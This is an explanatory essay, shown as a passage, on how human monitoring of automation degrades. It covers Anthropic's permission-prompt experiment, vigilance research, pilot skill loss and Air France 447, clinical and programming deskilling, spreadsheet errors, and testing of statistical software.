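The testers were also in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, they did not know they were supposed to look for something. The 13.6% therefore measures how often people notice danger without being asked to, and they would probably do better with clear instructions. Anthropic was testing its own product, chose the commands, and used the result to support making automated approval the default. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not publish how many safe commands the people or the classifier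 stopped in this experiment.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The rejected plans show that people using the same product can still read and object, at least when they are asked what they want done, and asked less often.

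### Is it reasonable to pay less attention?

A reviewer who has seen a machine succeed a thousand times has good reason to spend her time elsewhere. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, raised this objection to claims of complacency in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). Even someone who divides her attention perfectly among several instruments will miss some events, because she can't look at all of them at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than the best strategy required, not just that they missed faults.

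It can also be reasonable to demand stronger evidence of an error when errors are rare. In signal detection theory, a reviewer should object when what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Suppose that how suspicious outputs look follows a bell curve for both right and wrong outputs, and that wrong ones look 2.5 standard deviations more suspicious on average. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer catches 89% of errors when half the outputs are wrong but only 28% when 1% are, even though her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is the same in both cases. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she still catches 89% at an error rate of 1%. A low detection rate for rare errors is therefore justified only when a miss is not much worse than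 a false alarm, which is unlikely to be the case for tumours or bombs.

This account predicts that false alarms will fall along with detections, as they do in many experiments on vigilance and rare targets. People who begin a watch expecting frequent signals should become more reluctant to report them as they learn the true rate. The account also fits the finding that complacency disappears when monitoring is the only task, since people then have no other important work to attend to. It partly explains the gap between the constant and changeable systems too. Their average error rates were the same, but a system that keeps changing gives people more reason to keep looking.

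A sensible adjustment to rare errors does not explain why Mackworth's watchers recovered after a rest, since half an hour away from the clock gave them no new information about how often the pointer jumped. It also does not fit what Dewis and colleagues found about daydreaming. People whose minds had wandered took slightly longer over displays without a target, so they were not saving time. They also missed more targets and raised more false alarms, whereas sensibly raising their standard of evidence would have led to fewer false alarms.

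In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, so people do respond to the consequences of a miss. When reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect, though a different size of reward might have changed that. A low error rate is a weaker excuse for the physicians, since half the cases in the altered group came with wrong advice. But they could not know that in advance, and may have judged the model by their earlier experience of it.

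Missing an error was most excusable for Anthropic's testers, who lost nothing by approving a bad command and had seen only harmless prompts before it. If they approved it because they had nothing to lose, people who work on their own systems should be more careful, and giving reviewers a larger share of the loss should raise the detection rate. If their attention had drifted, shorter sessions and fewer prompts would help more than higher stakes. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the stakes and the number of earlier prompts independently, which Anthropic's did not do.

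## Pilots who monitor autopilots and seldom fly by hand

Aviation still requires pilots to monitor the autopilot, but they now do much less flying by hand. A pilot who notices that the autopilot has failed has to take over immediately, perhaps with skills she has hardly used for months, whereas someone who finds an error in a document can send it back to its author.

### From flying to monitoring

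Early airliner autopilots followed commands that pilots entered directly. Today pilots load a whole route into a flight management system, a computer that can guide the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audited the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Senior FAA officials told the auditors that pilots use automation for about 90% of flight time, though no industry-wide data confirmed it. Pilots rely on automation partly because airspace is crowded. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may now fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot to hold altitude there.

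The industry used to call the pilot who was not at the controls the "pilot not flying". According to the FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4*, official guidance promoted "pilot monitoring" instead in 2003, because accidents had repeatedly involved monitoring failures and it made more sense to describe pilots by what they were doing.

US rules still treat both pilots as capable of flying the aircraft. Airlines must train and test each pilot on every type of aircraft that pilot operates, and the pilot who is not flying must monitor the flight. Pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA has approved a lower height. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, "even for the entire flight".

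### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation of what can go wrong with this arrangement is based mainly on industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

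Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. This skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. If the process then responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether the machinery is faulty or he has misjudged his action.

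An operator who takes over from an automatic system has to work out what has gone wrong. People learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they recall that knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Because the automatic system handles ordinary conditions, operators take over mainly in unusual ones, which require more skill than usual even though the operators have had less practice.

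Watching is no easier, because attention fades, as it did in Mackworth's Clock Test. Designers add alarms to compensate, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

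Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would lack them. She suggested a short period of hand control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Operators at one plant she knew of apparently wanted more practice, since they switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were there.

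In her paper, she draws on earlier studies but doesn't estimate how quickly any of these skills fade. Research on pilots suggests that some skills last much longer than others.

### Which skills pilots keep

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

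Airline pilots who use automation still fly, and they are supposed to monitor what the computer does. To test whether that is enough to maintain their manual flying skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

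The pilots first followed a programmed route with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), then by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 ever practised that last kind of flying at work. In 48 attempts to hold an assigned course during the arrival, only one pilot strayed significantly when flying on basic instruments. Speed and altitude errors were more common by hand than on autopilot, but the differences during arrival and approach were not statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 6% in the other.

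The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which none of them practised. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged when to abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The more serious mistakes occurred when pilots failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

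The researchers also disabled the usual warnings of instrument failure, then made three instruments or groups of instruments give false readings. The numbers below are counts out of 16 pilots.

| Failure | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed off course or height, or triggered a stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
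| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. Yet with false airspeed readings, 15 of them slowed down until the warning went off for an approaching stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Half of them set off that warning at least four times. Pilots can therefore detect problems reliably and still respond to them poorly.

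Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer running, 20% of the answers were about something other than the flight, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they don't. The experiment had 16 volunteers and didn't control who daydreamed, so it can't rule out that some people are more distractible with or without the computer.

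Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft or compared them with similar pilots who still navigated by hand, so some may never have been good at these tasks. The silent copilot and disabled warnings also made the simulated failures harder to handle than most real ones. But the 1971 experiment did compare people's performance with their own earlier performance, and it found the same difference between handling and thinking skills, so loss of skill is the more likely explanation.

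Hand control may be somewhat less durable than these results suggest. In a 2010 simulator study of 30 US airline pilots, which the Office of Inspector General cites, average scores ranged from 3.2 out of 5 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns (the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land), all below the FAA standard of 4. About 80% of the pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, they had to fly the test without automatic thrust, a flight director or a computer map, and they may have used these aids in their usual hand flying. Flying a holding pattern without them also takes a good deal of mental navigation, so a low score could reflect clumsy handling or poor planning.

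### Air France 447

Shortly after two in the morning on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The pilot who took over then destabilised the aircraft with his control inputs.

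The French investigation agency BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how the co-pilot flying Air France 447 pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him to go down. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but neither co-pilot recognised the stall, nor did the captain when he returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

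This is close to the emergency Bainbridge described. The automation failed in unusual conditions, and two pilots who had been monitoring it had to fly by hand while diagnosing the fault. The monitoring pilot saw part of the problem, but neither pilot understood what was happening or kept up a correction long enough to save the aircraft.

The accident is weaker evidence that automation eroded skills the pilots once had. The investigators found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, so those skills can't have decayed. Other crews of similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in flight and landed safely, so the failure did not make a crash inevitable.

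### A safer system with less practised pilots

Flying became far safer during the decades when pilots handed most of the work to automation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engines, air traffic control, collision warnings and training all improved over the same period, so automation can't account for the whole fall. But the inspector general's audit, which criticises how the FAA handles reliance on automation, concludes that automation has contributed significantly to safety.

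Automation can make flying safer even as it weakens pilots' ability to take over. Suppose that pilots on older aircraft meet 100 dangerous situations and fail to recover from 10% of them, which causes ten accidents. Over the same number of flights, automation prevents 90 of these situations, but pilots get less practice and fail in 30% of the remaining ten. There are now three accidents instead of ten, even though a pilot who has to take over is three times as likely to fail. Going back to the older aircraft would be a mistake, but more practice could still prevent two of the three accidents.

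The example also shows why accident reports can mislead. In a highly automated fleet, a large share of accidents will involve pilots who monitored badly or took over badly, because the automation has already handled the easier cases. A 1994 study by US accident investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed. According to the FAA committee, such errors happen every day, and crews or air traffic controllers correct them. We can't tell from the 31 accidents how much a monitoring error adds to the danger without knowing how many uneventful flights also had such errors.

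### What regulators asked for

In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, though it gave no figures. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. Later that year, the FAA issued a rule that required more simulator training, including hand-flown arrivals and departures, recovery from stalls, and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

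The inspector general's auditors then visited nine randomly chosen airlines to see what had changed. Two of the airlines discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One of those two allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and the FAA had not found out whether its alert had led to more hand flying.

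Tests of the pilots' skill were not much more informative. None of the simulator programmes the auditors reviewed stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. One pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA said that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded. Only five of 19 training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, and FAA inspectors told the auditors that they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for the announcements pilots make to each other. So US aviation had required pilots to monitor the autopilot for decades without measuring how well they could do that or take over.

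The auditors asked for measures of monitoring skill that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The FAA declined to base training on such measures but agreed to define monitoring duties, and published *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). Its 2022 guidance on manual flying advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. It also advises airlines to surprise pilots in the simulator, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not measure their underlying skill. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. None of this advice is binding, and neither are the recommendations on manual flying from Europe's regulator, EASA.

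The US Air Line Pilots Association also wants its members to fly by hand regularly throughout their careers, according to FLYING Magazine's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*. The union opposes single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing the value of human skill, but the experiments support it on this point.

Airline pilots now fly by hand mostly during take-off and landing, and even this routine practice may shrink. In October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for approving an automated take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2, a regional jet with up to 146 seats. Embraer describes it as the first such system for commercial passenger jets (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

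### Doctors and programmers

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss outside aviation comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

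A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if lost skill caused all of it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things changed. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382), so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. The AI was supposed to raise detection, so either the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The doctors may also have come to expect a prompt and searched less carefully without one, a habit they could reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

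In a 2026 experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing faults, skills a person needs to review a machine's code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

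These programmers never had the skill to lose, so the experiment is more relevant to Bainbridge's later generations, who begin work after the automation has arrived, than to veteran pilots. It was also small and short, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more experience of the library. Within the AI group, participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it and may have been keener to learn in the first place.

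## Why spreadsheets were rarely checked

Like those programmers, many people who took up electronic spreadsheets had never made a habit of checking. Others had done the same sums on paper, where checking was part of the work.

Before 1979, a business that wanted to project its costs filled in a large paper grid called a ledger sheet or spreadsheet. Each row might hold one kind of expense and each column one month. Accountants' standard check was to add up the row totals and the column totals separately. If the two sums differed, they looked for the error.

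Sometimes a second person also checked the figures. *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) describes Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients. Jackson wrote in light pencil because he had to redo the whole sheet when a client asked what would happen if interest rose from 15% to 18%. He put each figure through a hand calculator, and an employee then checked it.

In 1978, Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, had the idea of moving the grid onto a small computer. He and the programmer Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, in late 1979. Its users typed numbers into some cells and formulas into others, and when they changed a number, the program recalculated everything that depended on it. Jackson told Levy that 20 hours of work now took him 15 minutes.

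At that speed, Jackson's old check would have taken far longer than the work itself, and his employee would have had to start again whenever a client changed an assumption. There was also less reason to check the arithmetic, because the programs calculated reliably apart from faults in some statistical functions. But they could not detect when a user's formula left out the last row, pointed to the wrong cell or added a cost instead of subtracting it. Every new spreadsheet was in effect a new program written by its user, so a tool check on VisiCalc gave no reason to trust the formulas that people typed into it.

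Those formulas were also hard to see. According to Levy, earlier financial models on large computers showed the formulas in one place and the results in another, while an electronic spreadsheet displayed a grid of finished-looking numbers. Mitch Kapor, chairman of the company that sold the rival program Lotus 1-2-3, told Levy that someone looking at the results had "no way of knowing what the rules are, unless somebody tells you". Levy found that people accepted these models without question because they looked authoritative and came from a computer.

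Showing people the formulas may not help them much, though. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an experiment in which people searched spreadsheets for planted errors. Participants found about half, and those who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers.

### A lapse, or a check that never existed

The most direct claim that people stopped checking comes from a magazine column. Borrett (1985), in *Risky Business*, wrote that most people paid less attention to checking when they used a spreadsheet program than when they worked by hand, and often did not even compare row and column totals. He had met many spreadsheet users through working in software support and running a user group, but he gave no figures.

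The cross-check was still worth making. Suppose the row totals in a budget add up to $400,000, but the formula for one column leaves out its last entry of $10,000. The column totals then add up to $390,000, and the mismatch reveals the faulty formula. But if the author forgot to include the rent, the two sums will match even though both are wrong.

Some people did check their spreadsheets. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts, and 60% reported comparing row and column totals. Among those who gave enough detail, 73% said that someone other than the author reviewed their spreadsheets. The researchers found most interviewees through personal contacts and relied on self-reports, so the true figures for offices in general may be lower.

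People seldom checked spreadsheets by reading the formulas. Almost all the interviewees (96%) relied on a "gut check" of whether the final figures looked reasonable, while 13% tried test cases and 7% used auditing software. "Formulas are only examined in depth if there's a reason," one said. Most of their organisations had no formal policy on spreadsheet quality, though financial services firms were an exception.

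Much spreadsheet work had never been done on paper. Frankston told Levy that people who would once have taken a guess now felt obliged to run the numbers. Panko (2007) observes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that nearly all spreadsheets go well beyond what people used to calculate by hand. This new work had no existing norm of checking that could lapse, and for most spreadsheet models, having someone else read the formulas never became the norm. Some accountants and clerks probably did check less once they moved their ledgers to a computer, though the evidence for this is thin.

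### How common the errors are

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has compiled audits of working spreadsheets for decades. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists seven audits covering 367 spreadsheets, 24% of which contained errors. British tax officials examined 273 of the 367 and counted only mistakes that meant more tax was due. Audits from 1997 onwards found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets, and Panko attributes the higher rate to better inspection methods. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) lists intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets, 94% of which had errors.

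Errors in individual cells are much rarer. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko collected, 967 people built spreadsheets on their own and got 3.9% of cells wrong on average. But a final figure may depend on a long chain of cells. If each cell has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among n cells is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 3.9% of cells are wrong, a chain of 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error, and a chain of 100 has a 98% chance. Even if only one cell in a thousand is wrong, a chain of 100 has a 10% chance of containing one.

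Powell and his colleagues at Dartmouth's business school doubt that the audits can support any precise rate. An earlier version of Panko's compilation gave an average cell error rate of 5.2%, based on 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of them came from a consultancy that reviewed models for financing projects. Its auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the distinct formulas in the first versions of these models. Those issues were not necessarily errors, and the developers revised the models six times on average before finishing them. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%.

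The Dartmouth researchers then audited 50 working spreadsheets themselves and found errors in 0.9% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on what they counted as an error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) objects that these audits averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and may have missed many errors. The auditors were also students and recent graduates who could not question the spreadsheet's author, as Powell, Baker and Lawson explain in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008). Such an auditor can spot a formula that points to a blank cell, but may not know that the author forgot a cost. The true error rate is therefore probably higher. But even a rate of 1% gives a chain of 100 cells a 63% chance of containing an error.

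### An error is not always a wrong answer

Some errors have no effect on the current results. If someone types this year's tax rate directly into a formula, the answer is right until the rate changes. Others affect a figure that nobody uses, or change the total by a few dollars.

Researchers at Dartmouth had tried to measure the difference in an earlier study. Five organisations each volunteered five spreadsheets. Two researchers independently examined each spreadsheet, asked its developer which of the problems they had found were real errors, then corrected those and recorded how much the results changed. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) reproduces the figures. Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets contained an error, but only 11 contained one that changed a number. Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on the results, and the worst changed a figure by $110 million.

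Of these spreadsheets, 64% contained an error and 44% gave at least one wrong number. A wrong number does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, and Powell and colleagues found almost no research on whether such errors affect decisions. Experienced auditors told Panko in 2003 that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. Yet in one accounting firm's audit of 23 spreadsheets, 91% had results that were off by at least 5%. Firms may send auditors their most complicated or troublesome models, so the 91% figure may not apply to spreadsheets in general.

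The higher figures still circulate without these distinctions. In August 2024, Slashdot's *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors* presented 94% as a recent finding, although Panko had reported the same percentage years before. Panko's 94% counted errors of any kind in some of the audits, and most of those spreadsheets may have had no critical error.

### Why so few people looked

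Companies that write software usually employ people to test it. The author of a spreadsheet is often also its main user, and can start relying on the results as soon as they appear, without anyone else having to look at the file.

Spreadsheet errors are also hard to see in the results. A faulty program may crash, but a formula that adds up the wrong rows still produces a plausible number. Testing that number requires knowing the right answer, and Panko points out that the spreadsheet's answer is usually the only one available. One analyst told Caulkins and colleagues about finding an error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the presentation to the board. A formula had pointed to a blank cell, and the result had passed many gut checks. A large nonprofit used a faulty worksheet for several years, which affected contracts worth about $10 million.

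People who notice few of their errors have little reason to think they make many. In a 1999 experiment that Panko describes, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class this, well over half raised their hands to say they were among the 14% who had not.

Careful inspection does find errors, but it takes a lot of work. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had sixty students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors, and the groups caught 83%. The groups only pooled errors that their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught.

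If the three students in each group had missed errors independently, together they would have caught 95% of them. They caught fewer, evidently because some errors were hard for everyone. The students also knew they were looking for errors, and Panko took steps to stop them rushing, so a busy colleague who glances over a file will probably catch fewer still. Panko recommends team inspection modelled on the method Fagan introduced at IBM, but few software teams kept that method up, even though they were paid to produce reliable programs.

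Managers may have decided that checking spreadsheets was too expensive. Programmers spend between a quarter and 40% of their development time on testing, and Panko reports, based on informal comments rather than a survey, that people often call the cost of testing spreadsheets prohibitive. Some of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had clearly considered the cost. One public manager refused to hire extra staff to check spreadsheets, and a government analyst sometimes had half an hour to produce one. But in most organisations without a policy, nobody had compared the cost of checking with the losses it might prevent, and many interviewees said, in effect, that they had never thought about it.

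The break-even rule would also direct the most checking to spreadsheets where an error would do the most damage. But at least eight interviewees said that important spreadsheets got less review, because they were confidential, the decision was urgent or a senior executive had built them alone.

Some managers had a better reason for accepting errors. They treated a spreadsheet as one source of information among several and expected to notice a badly wrong figure using their own judgement. That safeguard works only when a person makes the decision. At one health insurer, a spreadsheet triggered reimbursements that were too high because the units for prescription pills had changed, and the payments went out automatically.

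The reviews of project finance models show that a norm of careful checking can develop. In the earlier Dartmouth study, one of the five organisations, a small consulting company, supplied five spreadsheets with no errors. Croll calculates that this was very unlikely to be chance and infers that the company had a deliberate process for removing errors. However, the company chose which spreadsheets to submit, and the researchers mention its educated staff and demanding culture but no particular checking procedure.

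### Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a six-page paper on public debt and growth. They reported that in advanced economies with debt above 90% of national income, output shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. Supporters of government spending cuts cited the paper widely.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the result with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, and failed. According to the World Economic Forum (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff then agreed to share their spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, although Belgium alone had 26 years of debt above 90%.

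Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, calculated average growth of 2.2% for the high-debt countries. The missing rows became famous, but they accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two results. Most of the rest came from excluding some available years and from a weighting method in which a country with one year of high debt could count as much as a country with many. Rogoff (2013) admitted the formula error but accused the critics of misrepresentation and of ignoring later research.

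Anyone who opened the file and counted the countries could have found the missing rows, but for three years readers had only the published results. Checking the formulas was not enough to find the other problems, because a formula can correctly apply a questionable weighting method. Herndon and his colleagues had to reconstruct the whole analysis, and they asked for the file only because their own numbers disagreed with the published ones.

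### Genes that turned into dates

In genetics, spreadsheet errors went unchecked even though they were visible and the files were public. By default, Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date, so it changed the gene symbol SEPT1 to 1 September and MARCH1 to 1 March. Barry Zeeberg and colleagues warned about this in *Mistaken Identifiers* in 2004.

Twelve years later, Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta used a program to scan the files that accompany papers in 18 journals. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) reported converted names in 704 of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, or about 20%. *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned* (2021), on a larger scan by Mandhri Abeysooriya, Ziemann and colleagues, reported such errors in 3,436 of 11,117 such papers from 2014 to 2020, or 31%. The second program recognised more kinds of conversion,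 so the higher rate does not show that scientists had become more careless, but the 2016 warning had not solved the problem.

A date in a list of genes is easy to recognise, but the list may run to thousands of rows, and the paper's argument may not depend on any one of them. Leaving the error in then does the authors little harm, but a researcher who reuses the file may miss a gene. The scans counted affected papers but did not determine how many conclusions were wrong.

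In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it had changed the symbols Excel converted to dates. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that lets users turn the conversion off. Both changes prevent the error without anyone having to check for it, but files that use the old symbols are still at risk under Excel's default settings.

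## Testing statistical software, compilers and proof checkers instead of each result

Excel's new setting prevents one kind of error in every file where people use it. People who calculated by hand had no program to fix, so they had to check the numbers for errors.

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. From the 1760s, the British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne employed computers to work at home on the *Nautical Almanac*, whose tables sailors used to find their position. Two people calculated the same figures separately, and a third compared their results. If each got 1% of entries wrong, independently of the other, both would be wrong on only one entry in 10,000. Maskelyne dismissed two computers after discovering that they had copied from each other. The science writer Dionysius Lardner reported in 1834 that even people who worked separately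 often made exactly the same mistakes.

Computers could also check a table by its differences, without recalculating any entry. This table of squares has two digits swapped in one entry.

| Number | Square | Increase from previous square | Change in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 441 | | |
| 22 | 484 | 43 | |
| 23 | 529 | 45 | 2 |
| 24 | 567 | 38 | −7 |
| 25 | 625 | 58 | 20 |
| 26 | 676 | 51 | −7 |
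| 27 | 729 | 53 | 2 |

The numbers in the last column should all be 2. An entry that is wrong by e changes three of them, by e, −2e and e. Here they are off by −9, 18 and −9, so the entry for the square of 24 is 9 too low and should be 576. For logarithms and most other functions, the differences never become exactly constant, but in a finely spaced table they change so smoothly that a wrong digit is still easy to see.

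Differencing shows only whether the entries fit together. If the computer had added 5 to every square, the differences would have looked perfect.

### Longley's hand calculation

In the 1960s, economists began to use electronic computers for regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with several others. In *An Appraisal of Least Squares Programs for the Electronic Computer*, James Longley (1967) worked out a regression by hand and compared his answers with those of several programs. He used 16 years of US employment figures and six other variables, including national output and population. Most of the programs he tested gave accurate results only if he altered the data or the program.

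Several of Longley's variables had risen together, so a program had to separate their effects using small differences between large numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, and rounding can wipe out such a difference. It can happen even when a program calculates a variance, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The variance of 10,000,001, 10,000,002 and 10,000,003 is 1. A common shortcut adds up the squares of the three numbers, subtracts a third of the square of their sum, and halves the result:

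(300,000,120,000,014 − 300,000,120,000,012) ÷ 2 = 1.

A program that keeps eight digits rounds both large numbers to 300,000,120,000,000 and gets 0. If it first subtracts the average from each original value, it works with −1, 0 and 1 and gets the right answer. So a program can follow a correct formula exactly and still give wrong results.

In 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a public test made up of such problems. NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* describes the collection of 58 datasets, including Longley's, with certified answers. For the linear problems, NIST staff carried 500 digits through every calculation. For the nonlinear ones, they accepted an answer only if at least two algorithms and software packages agreed on it.

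McCullough (1999), in *Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software*, tested SAS, SPSS and S-Plus. He found weaknesses in the random number generators of all three, in S-Plus's correlation procedure, and in two estimation procedures in SAS and SPSS. Some vendors responded publicly. SHAZAM, a package for economists, got a better variance algorithm and a new random number generator after McCullough reviewed it. Stata publishes a script with Longley's data and the certified answers so that customers can run the test themselves.

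Excel did worse. *Assessing Excel VBA Suitability for Monte Carlo Simulation*, a 2015 paper that defends some uses of the program, quotes critics who thought nobody should use Excel's statistical procedures until Microsoft had documented that they were correct. McCullough and Berry Wilson reported in 2005 that Microsoft had fixed some errors in Excel 2003 but introduced others. The new random number generator, which was supposed to produce numbers between 0 and 1, sometimes produced negative ones. A test of a program therefore applies only to the version tested.

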